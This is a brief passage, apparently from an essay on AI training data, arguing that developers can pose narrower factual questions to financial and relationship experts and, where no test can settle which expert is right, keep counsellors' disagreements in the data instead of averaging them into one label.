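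Testing won't settle differences in values, but a developer can ask experts narrower questions. An adviser can estimate the risk to the house deposit and leave the asker to decide whether to take it. A counsellor can explain that monitoring someone's phone and timing their shopping trips are signs of coercive control, without deciding whether an affair is forgivable. Facts can never be fully separated from values, because choosing which risks to mention influences the decision. For relationship advice, where no test is likely to show which expert is right, asking counsellors with different approaches and keeping their disagreements in the data would be safer than averaging their answers into one label.
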